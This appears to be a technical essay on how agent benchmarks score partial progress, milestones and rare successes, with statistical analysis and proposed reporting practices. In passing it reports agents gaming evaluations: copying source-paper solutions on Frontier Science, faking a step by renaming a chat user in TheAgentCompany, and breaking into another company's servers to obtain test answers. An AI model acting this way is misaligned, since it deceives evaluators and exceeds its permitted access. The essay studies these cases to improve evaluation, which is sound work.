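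Counting every violation can also make agents look worse than they are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 trials (83%) that had received full marks from τ²-bench. But one of the violations was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but few customers would notice. The model did this in 128 of 140 trials. If the 58 trials were among those 140, at least 46 of them contained this violation.

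An agent can also mislead evaluators without breaking any rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 960 attempts by two models at Frontier Science, a set of problems that agents are supposed to solve themselves. Of the 494 attempts that passed, an automated audit flagged 331 (67%), mostly because the agent had found the problem's source paper and copied its solution. The audit probably missed some cases, since it caught only 29 of 38 copied solutions in a sample labelled by hand. It also wrongly flagged two of the sample's 12 genuine solutions.

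Shao and colleagues report that scores were 0.447 lower without the source paper. This equals the difference between the average scores of runs that closely matched the paper (0.850) and the rest (0.403). If the reported figure comes only from comparing those two groups, other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Either way, a high score on these problems is poor evidence that a model can derive the answers.

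Some bad routes leave evidence in the final result, so a grader can catch them without following the agent's steps. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a code repository as requested but left a secret access key in one of the files, where anyone who inspected the upload could find it. Another of the benchmark's examples is a request for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. A more thorough check of the result would catch both problems. It would not catch a missing identity check, because the refund itself doesn't show whether the agent made one.

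### A test for route requirements

To decide whether to require a step, an evaluator can ask whether the person who set the task would reject the result if the step were missing.

A company would reject a refund paid without an identity check, even if the money went to the right customer, because an agent that skips the check will eventually pay a thief. The check must also come before the payment, because a later check can't stop the money from going to the wrong person. But a person who asked for a clean egg in the microwave would not reject it because it came from the counter. The evaluation should require the agent to open the fridge only if the person wanted an egg from there, and the instructions should then say so.

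The test can also show which parts of a requirement matter. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluation includes a sample grader for a refund task that requires the agent to call three tools, which verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. The grader also checks separately that the refund went through. The identity check and the limit on the amount both pass the test. But a company would presumably accept any approved way of establishing identity, so requiring one tool may be too strict. The guide uses the sample to illustrate the available kinds of grader, not to recommend a design.

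Whether the route matters can depend on who set the task. A scientist who only needs the solution to a Frontier Science problem would be happy with one copied from a paper, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can derive it would not, because a copied solution, like a lucky guess, doesn't demonstrate that skill. That evaluator should forbid searching for the source or, better, make it impossible.

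A step that passes the test becomes part of the definition of success. That makes it a necessary milestone, so a product estimate loses nothing by counting it. But it should not be treated as just one milestone among many, because an ordinary progress score would then give 90% to an agent that skips the identity check and completes the other nine steps of a ten-step refund.

An agent can fake even a required step. In *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 175 tasks at a simulated software firm, one agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to question in the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A grader that checked only the recipient's name would have credited the agent with asking the right person.

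### Why 80% of the steps is not an 80% chance

Even when an evaluation requires the right steps, partial credit can make an agent look much closer to finishing than it is. Progress scores and success rates can differ especially widely when some steps are harder than others.

Suppose a task has ten steps that the agent must complete in order. It has a 99% chance of passing each of nine steps once it gets there, and a 5% chance of passing the other one. Its success rate is

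$$0.99^9 \times 0.05 \approx 4.6\%$$

wherever the hard step comes. The average progress score depends almost entirely on its position:

| Position of the hard step | Average progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 4.6% |
| Fifth | 42% | 4.6% |
| Last | 86% | 4.6% |

In many tasks, the easy steps come first. An agent usually opens the files, logs in and finds the data before it has to reconcile conflicting records or check its own work. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents handle individual actions well but lose track of constraints and skip final checks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* makes a similar claim about agents that turn web material into finished documents.

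The score can also fail to show which improvements matter. Suppose the hard step comes last, and one developer makes the nine easy steps certain to pass while another raises the chance of passing the hard step from 5% to 50%. The average progress score rises to about 90% in both cases, but the success rate is 5% after the first change and 46% after the second.

Published results show smaller versions of this. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 18.2%). In the benchmark's analysis of task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

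*OSWorld 2.0* also concludes that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion. Its own figures don't fit this conclusion well. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) as GPT-5.5, and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit and 7.6 points higher on completion. These are different models, so the comparison can't show what extra computation would do for either one.

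#### A ranking that depends on the score

The main score in OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues' test of computer use, is stricter than a progress score because a task counts only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal.

| Model | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with all of them completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 76.7% |
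| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% |

These four models rank in opposite order in the two columns. Tasks averaged about nine subgoals, which works out to roughly two missed subgoals per failed task for Luna and about five for Opus 4.8. Luna's misses were spread over more tasks. The differences in the last column are small for a test with 305 tasks, so concluding that Opus 4.8 is better at finishing would be risky. But someone who saw only the first column would think Luna was clearly ahead.

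Subgoal records are more useful for explaining how an agent works. Opus 4.8 made progress with 92.5% of its clicks aimed at a feasible subgoal, compared with 39.0% for MiniMax M3, which often missed the button it was trying to press. Claude Opus 5 gave up on impossible subgoals after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for 39.8. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions. Developers could act on each of these findings, which an outcome grader would not reveal.

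Wang and colleagues also argue for looking at the process because stronger agents are better at reaching a correct result by undesirable means. They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers to get the answers to a test. Subgoals can help expose such a run, provided they describe work the user asked for. For instance, one OSWorld-Pro task requires a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation, and its subgoals include a table of contents and totals calculated with formulas. Both are parts of the requested product, and the user would presumably object if either were missing.

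### What different rules do with a missing step

Several benchmarks try to keep partial credit from being mistaken for success. TheAgentCompany sets aside half of the score for finishing:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\times S_{\text{full}}$$

Here S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns nine of ten points scores 0.45, and the last point raises its score to 1.

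The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. The published score is always halfway between the completion rate and the average share of points earned, so the model earned about 48.3% of the available points on average. The formula therefore only halves the overstatement. In the ten-step example with the hard step last, an agent that succeeds 4.6% of the time would still score about 45%.

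*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives no credit if the agent fails a mandatory requirement, and partial credit if it misses only other requirements. On one set of tasks, a Gemini model had an average score of 0.513 and fully passed 38.5% of its attempts. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) instead uses the predecessor rule, under which every check that depends on a failed check also fails. It reports the resulting partial score alongside the success rate.

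The table applies these rules to two trials that each complete nine of ten equally weighted steps. In the first, the agent skips a mandatory identity check that all the other steps depend on. In the second, it misses only the last step, which is not mandatory under the *Bank-World* rule.

| Rule | Identity check missing | Last step missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share of steps | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| TheAgentCompany | 0.45 | 0.45 |
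| *WebArena-Pro* | 0 | 0.9 |
| *Bank-World* | 0 | 0.9 |
| OSWorld-Pro, headline figure | 0 | 0 |

TheAgentCompany's rule discourages unfinished work but treats a skipped safeguard the same as an ordinary omission. The rules of *Bank-World* and *WebArena-Pro* distinguish the two. But 0.9 is still a misleading score for the second trial if the agent almost never passes the last step. No choice of weights fixes this completely, because a weight usually reflects how important a step is, while the chance of finishing depends on how hard the remaining steps are.

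### The case for graded credit

Pass/fail scores, however, stop separating agents once most of them pass. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published runs, including some from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. When they counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten models were statistically indistinguishable. The contest scores from the same runs divided those ten into three groups.

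Raising the pass mark so that a run had to match the contest winner separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task. Dong and colleagues argue that any single pass mark distinguishes agents only within a narrow range of ability, while graded credit works across a wider one.

They recommend combining a pass/fail gate with a measure of quality. If J is the quantity being measured, such as a program's running time, the score for a task is

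$$s = G \times \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't, so a program that gives wrong answers scores 0 however fast it is. A valid result scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline and 1 if it matches the reference solution. If the original program takes 80 seconds and the reference solution takes 20, a valid program that takes 40 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 seconds scores 2.

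This differs from milestone credit because the formula measures how good a finished result is, not how far an unfinished attempt got. In tests on ALE-Bench, partial credit below the median human's level left the top ten tied, and only credit for exceeding that level separated them. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of making software faster, partial credit below the reference separated the models best. So graded credit helps in the range where the agents' results differ, which may be below or above the reference.

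Many agent tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. For example, a customer either gets the right refund or doesn't. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from three other benchmarks.

### Grading the product and giving partial credit

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced, not the path it took, and to give partial credit on tasks with several parts. These recommendations are compatible because partial credit, which often goes to steps on a path, can go to parts of the product instead. If a user asks for a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation, and the agent makes only two of them, a grader can give credit for those two regardless of which came first or what software the agent used. *OSWorld 2.0* grades this way when it compares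 its checkpoints with the final state of the computer.

Anthropic's guide gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and calls this meaningfully better than failing immediately. The company wants both of the completed steps done, so giving credit for them doesn't commit the grader to one route. Giving credit for opening the fridge would, because that step matters only as a way to reach the goal.

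The evaluation can then report both the partial score and whether the agent completed the whole task. The support agent gets credit for two of the three parts, so its developer knows to look at the refund step. It still fails the task because the customer has not received the refund.

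## How design choices move a capability estimate

When agents succeed without following the listed milestones, for whatever reason, the resulting error in a product estimate depends only on the share of their successes that happen this way.

### The effect of off-list successes

Let P be the true success rate and q the share of successful trials that are off-list. Every success is either ordered or off-list, so the ordered success rate is

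$$P_{\text{ordered}} = P - qP = (1-q)\,P$$

A product estimate multiplies the agent's success rates from each milestone to the next. As long as restarting the agent doesn't change its chances, the result approximates how often the agent succeeds by reaching every milestone in order, so it leaves out successes by other routes. If those make up a share q of all successes, the estimate centres on (1 − q) times the true success rate, however many trials the evaluator runs. The true rate is about 1.1 times the estimate when q is 10%, twice the estimate when q is 50%, and 100 times the estimate when q is 99%.

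Restarts are often not sound. Let R be the factor by which restarting changes the ordered rate. The product estimate then centres on

$$(1-q)\,R\,P$$

R can be above 1 when the agent restarts from states cleaner than those it would have produced. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. That gap probably exaggerates R because some of those earlier changes were failed fixes, whereas the later factors in a product estimate apply only to agents that passed the earlier milestones.

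The two errors can cancel. If 40% of successes are off-list and restarting raises the ordered rate by two thirds, the product estimate equals the true success rate by accident. Peng and colleagues recommend comparing the two through the "horizon residual", the logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one. In the notation used here, it is

$$\log\frac{(1-q)RP}{P} = \log(1-q) + \log R$$

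A residual of zero can therefore mean that both assumptions hold or that both fail. Peng and colleagues treat the residual as a sign of a mismatch that needs further experiments to explain.

Grading whole trials both ways separates the two errors. In the scavenger hunt that Højmark's team tested, the product estimate was 39.2%, the ordered rate 46% and the outcome rate 79%. Dividing the product estimate by the ordered rate gives an R of about 0.85, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. Dividing the ordered rate by the outcome rate gives 0.58, so off-list successes caused most of the error.

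### Which way each choice pushes

The table compares each design choice with an otherwise identical evaluation that avoids it.

| Design choice | Progress score | Product estimate | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a step that some solutions skip | lower | lower | no effect |
| Fixing the order of independent steps | lower, or no effect under the whenever rule | lower | no effect |
| Using a grader that misses intermediate steps | lower | lower | no effect |
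| Ending the list before the task is finished | higher | higher | no effect |
| Adding easy steps before a hard one | higher | no effect on average | no effect |
| Making intermediate results easy to guess | higher | either way | higher, if the agent can then finish |
| Restarting from a reference solution | not used | either way | not used |
| Prescribing one method in the instructions | either way | either way | either way |
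| Accepting too few correct final answers | lower | lower | lower |
| Accepting a forbidden shortcut to the result | higher | higher | higher |

Most mistakes in the milestone list don't affect outcome scores, but any mistake in the task or the final check can. An evaluator who switches from milestones to outcomes should put the effort saved on the list into checking final results.

The entry for easy steps applies when the estimate is a plain product of observed success rates. In the DeepMind team's Bayesian version, the prior also lowers the estimate with every added milestone.

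### When a biased estimate is more accurate

A product estimate can be too low on average and still be closer to the truth than a count of successful whole trials, because the count is so noisy when successes are rare. To compare them, statisticians use the *root-mean-square error*, the square root of the average squared distance from the true value. It combines both kinds of error:

$$\text{(typical error)}^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

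Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 1/400, or 0.25%, and half of its successes don't follow the listed milestones. It then completes the milestones in order in 1/800 of its attempts. If the task has two equally hard milestones, the agent passes each about 3.5% of the time.

With 100 trials per milestone, the product estimate has a bias of 0.125 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.098 points, giving a typical error of 0.16 points. A count from 100 whole trials has no bias, but its typical error is 0.50 points. The product estimate's error is about a third as large, even though it leaves out half of the successes.

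| Trials per milestone, or whole trials | Typical error of the product estimate | Typical error of the whole-trial count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 points | 0.50 points |
| 400 | 0.13 points | 0.25 points |
| 1,500 | 0.13 points | 0.13 points |
| 10,000 | 0.13 points | 0.05 points |

More trials reduce the noise but not the bias, so the product hardly improves after the first few hundred. Estimates from whole trials become more accurate than the product at about 1,540 trials.

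This crossing point is roughly where the variance of the whole-trial count, P(1 − P)/N, equals the squared bias, (qP)². Solving for N gives

$$N \approx \frac{1-P}{q^2\,P}$$

The formula gives about 1,600 whole trials in the example, which is slightly too many because it ignores the noise in the product. If only 10% of successes were off-list, it would take about 37,000 whole trials to be more accurate than the product. Far fewer are needed when success is common. In the scavenger hunt, where the success rate is 79%, an estimate from two whole trials would have a smaller typical error than the bias from off-list successes alone.

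The case for multiplying milestones is strongest when successes are rare and nearly all of them follow the list. But when successes are rare, evaluators have little or no data on how many don't follow it.

#### An accurate estimate can be a bad upper bound

For a dangerous capability, evaluators usually want an upper limit on the success rate. In the example, extra testing makes this limit more misleading. With only 100 trials per milestone, the margin for noise is wide enough that the limit would often be above the true rate of 0.25%. With 10,000 trials per milestone, the limit would typically be about 0.14%, well below the true rate.

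If an agent fails all 100 end-to-end trials, the evaluator can say with 97.5% confidence that its success rate is at most 3.6%. This limit is a poor estimate, since it is 14 times the true rate in the example. But it is a valid upper bound whichever route the agent might take, provided that the final check works and the tests reflect real use.

Typical error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which may not match their costs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* discusses penalties that treat them differently. One of these, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

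$$m - \log m - 1, \qquad m = \frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{estimate}}$$

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. In experiments on small language models, the choice of penalty changed which method did best. The researchers' own method often did best when the penalty was symmetric, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when the penalty was larger for underestimates.

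In the example, 100 whole trials would give an estimate of zero 78% of the time, and the Itakura–Saito loss for that estimate is infinite. This seems a reasonable argument against reporting a zero count as an estimate of a dangerous ability. The researchers propose a variant that stays finite, so evaluators can still compare methods that sometimes give zero.

### Counting every finish as a pass

Rare-event simulation offers a way to remove the bias without finding every route in advance. One version is adaptive multilevel splitting, which physicists use to study events such as a molecule moving from one stable arrangement to another. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe it roughly as follows:

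1. Run a batch of simulations to their end and record the highest level of progress that each one reached.
2. Discard the simulations that reached the lowest level.
3. Replace each one with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when that survivor first passed the discarded level. Continue the copy with fresh random numbers.
4. Repeat until the whole batch is above the top level.
5. Multiply the shares that survived each round, then multiply by the share of the final batch that reached the goal.

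Bréhier and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average no matter how the researchers measure progress. A poor measure makes the estimate noisier. Their proof requires only that the goal lie above the top level, so that no simulation can reach the goal without passing every level.

An ordinary milestone list breaks this requirement whenever an agent can finish without passing a milestone. The repair is to redefine each level. An agent passes level k if it has passed the first k milestones in order *or has finished the task*. The levels are now nested, meaning that everything at one level is also at the levels below it, and the last level is success itself. The product of the conditional rates therefore equals the true success rate for any list of milestones:

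$$P(\text{success}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(\text{success}\mid L_{n-1})$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 agents open the fridge in the egg task, and half of those finish. Another five finish with an egg from the counter and never open the fridge, so the true success rate is 15%. Counting only the listed route gives 20% × 50%, or 10%. With the new definition, the counter group also passes the first level. That makes 25 agents, of whom 15 finish, and the estimate becomes 25% × 60%, or 15%.

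Starting states must come from trials that passed the level, including finished ones. The proof also assumes the Markov property, so the saved states must be complete.

Milestones also produce ties, since many trials reach exactly the same level. Bréhier and colleagues show that careless handling of ties can bias adaptive multilevel splitting, which has to discard every simulation tied at the lowest level. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the levels in advance, as in the multilevel splitting that *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* describes.

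#### What the repair costs

With the repair, evaluators can no longer stop a trial when it fails a milestone, because it might still succeed another way.

The earlier agent has a true success rate of 0.25%. If each half of the task takes an hour and every off-list success skips the first milestone, the original method needs 200 hours to run 100 trials of each half. With the repair, about 96 of the first 100 trials miss the milestone and run for two hours instead of one, so the total rises to about 296 hours.

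The repaired estimate is unbiased but much noisier. On average, only one in eight batches of 100 would contain an off-list success. Estimates from the other seven would centre on about 0.125%, as before, while the eighth would be a full percentage point higher. If evaluators add finished trials directly and use all the second-half trials on unfinished ones, the typical error is about 0.37 points. Spending the 296 hours on 148 whole trials instead would give a typical error of 0.41 points, so the repair helps very little here. If only 10% of successes are off-list, the repair's typical error falls to 0.22 points.

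The method has little advantage on an unlisted route because it can find that route only by running trials to the end. Bréhier and colleagues describe a related problem, "apparent bias", in which different measures of progress give confidence intervals that don't overlap. This can happen even though each method is unbiased, because too few repetitions included the rare paths that matter. They suggest comparing several measures as a check. Evaluators could do the same with two different milestone lists and treat a large disagreement as a sign that they need more trials.

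#### Keeping the attempts that look unpromising

Højmark and colleagues suggested in 2024 that evaluators look at rare-event methods, including *weighted ensemble sampling*. This method also gives more computing time to promising attempts, but it keeps some of the others and adjusts their weights to compensate.

Suppose an evaluator pauses 100 attempts partway through, when four have passed a milestone and 96 have not. The evaluator could continue with 50 copies from each group, weighting each copy by the share of all attempts it represents, which is 0.08% in the first group and 1.92% in the second. The estimated success rate is the sum of the weights of the copies that succeed. A copy that skips the milestone and succeeds by an unlisted route therefore still counts, adding 1.92 percentage points to the estimate.

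Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied weighted ensemble sampling to harmful text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They paused partly written responses at intervals, grouped them by signs of whether they would become harmful, and reallocated copies among the groups. Their estimator is unbiased for any grouping, so a bad guess about which responses will become harmful can make the estimate less precise but does not bias it. They tested the method on single responses to a fixed prompt, not on agents that use tools.

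Other recent work on language models also does not closely resemble agent tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often randomly generated prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive responses. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Its stages are rising thresholds on the behaviour itself, such as response length, so no response can reach a later stage without passing the earlier ones.

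*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) described the field in February as "still in its infancy". None of these works estimates how often an agent completes a long task. Making that estimate would be harder because evaluators would have to copy the whole computer environment at each restart, but they can often do this for tasks in software containers.

### Trends between models

Off-list successes can distort comparisons over time even more than single estimates. Suppose an older model succeeds 30% of the time and 10% of its successes are off-list. A newer one succeeds 45% of the time, but 40% of its successes are off-list. The product estimates centre on

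$$0.30 \times 0.90 = 27\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45 \times 0.60 = 27\%$$

An evaluator would see no progress even though the success rate had risen by half. If the newer model's off-list share were 50%, its estimate would drop to 22.5% and the model would look worse than its predecessor.

The same error can make models appear to improve when they haven't. If two models both succeed 30% of the time, but the off-list share of successes falls from 40% for the first to 10% for the second, the estimate rises from 18% to 27%. Rewriting the instructions to steer agents towards the listed route could cause this. A constant off-list share would leave relative trends intact, because it would lower every estimate by the same proportion.

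#### Evidence that agents move away from a fixed list

The training study *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence of drift. Zheng, Mo and colleagues trained small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to operate Android phones, rewarding them for finishing tasks and for passing milestones. Some runs used a fixed list of milestones, while others used a method called ADMIRE, in which a language model updated the list when the agent found a better route.

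Zheng and colleagues counted how often an agent passed each of four milestones in a task that required deleting a note. With a fixed list of milestones, most passes were at the first two, and passes at the last two dropped sharply. With an updated list, the agent kept passing all four late into training. The researchers conclude that the agent's route had moved away from the fixed list as it learned.

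This is plausible but rests on one task. Their grader also let a missed milestone block the later ones, as the AndroidLens grader does, so the drop doesn't show how many steps the agent changed.

Updating the milestones had a modest effect on final performance. On AndroidWorld, both model sizes scored 2.6 percentage points higher with the updated milestones than with a fixed list written by human annotators, a difference of three tasks out of 116. On a second benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with the fixed list (63.0%) than with the updated milestones (61.1%).

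The study is about training small models with rewards, not evaluating frontier models, but it suggests that an agent can drift from the list even when it is rewarded for following it. An evaluation usually offers no such reward, although its instructions may steer the agent.

If evaluators updated an evaluation's milestones for each new model, the scores would no longer measure the same thing. They can regrade saved trajectories from older models with the new list. For a product estimate, they would also have to restart the older models at the new milestones. If they have enough successful whole trials, comparing outcome rates is simpler.

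### What to report

Readers need to know how a figure treats unlisted routes before they use it. If any whole trials succeeded, evaluators should grade them both by final answer and by milestones, and publish the counts. For the scavenger hunt, they could write, "79 of 100 whole trials reached the correct answer, and 46 of those also passed every milestone in order. The off-list share was 42%, with a 95% range of about 32–53%."

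The number of successes matters as much as the percentage. Two of the three successes on the "agent script" task were off-list, but with such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

Evaluators should also state what kind of claim each figure supports:

| Figure | What it can support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of whole trials that succeeded | estimate | the final check is accurate |
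| Product with restarts sampled from the agent's own passes | estimate of a lower bound | the saved states include everything that matters |
| Product with restarts from a reference solution | rough estimate that may err either way | none that makes it a bound by itself |
| Upper limit from a product | upper bound | no other route exists, and real conditions are no easier than the prepared states |
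| Upper limit from whole trials | upper bound | the tests represent real use |

The second row is only an estimate of a lower bound because the product can exceed the true rate by chance. An evaluator who needs a firm lower bound can use the lower end of the product's confidence interval.

When no whole trial succeeds, evaluators don't know what share of successes would come from routes outside the milestone list, but they can show how much that share could change the estimate. The DeepMind team's upper limit for "Implement paper" was below 1 in 2,700 per trial. If that limit holds for the listed route but nine in ten successes would come from other routes, the limit for all routes is ten times higher, or below 1 in 270. Readers can then judge whether the higher limit would change their decision. If evaluators ran whole trials, they should also report the upper limit from those trials.

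A report should also specify how many attempts a figure covers. A success rate of 1/400 per trial gives a 22% chance of at least one success in 100 independent trials. If half of the successes use solutions that aren't on the evaluator's list, and the evaluator counts only the rest, the calculated chance falls to 12%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues distinguish complete trials from attempts at single milestones because a limit on one doesn't apply to the other.

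Peng and colleagues also recommend that evaluators who restart an agent from checkpoints describe the state and history it receives at each one, any information the checkpoint reveals, and the time, tokens and retries allowed. Evaluators should calculate the product before running the whole trials, so that the trial results can't influence their choice of milestones. They should then repeat the calculation with other reasonable lists of milestones. If some lists give a higher success rate than the whole trials and others give a lower one, evaluators should publish the range.
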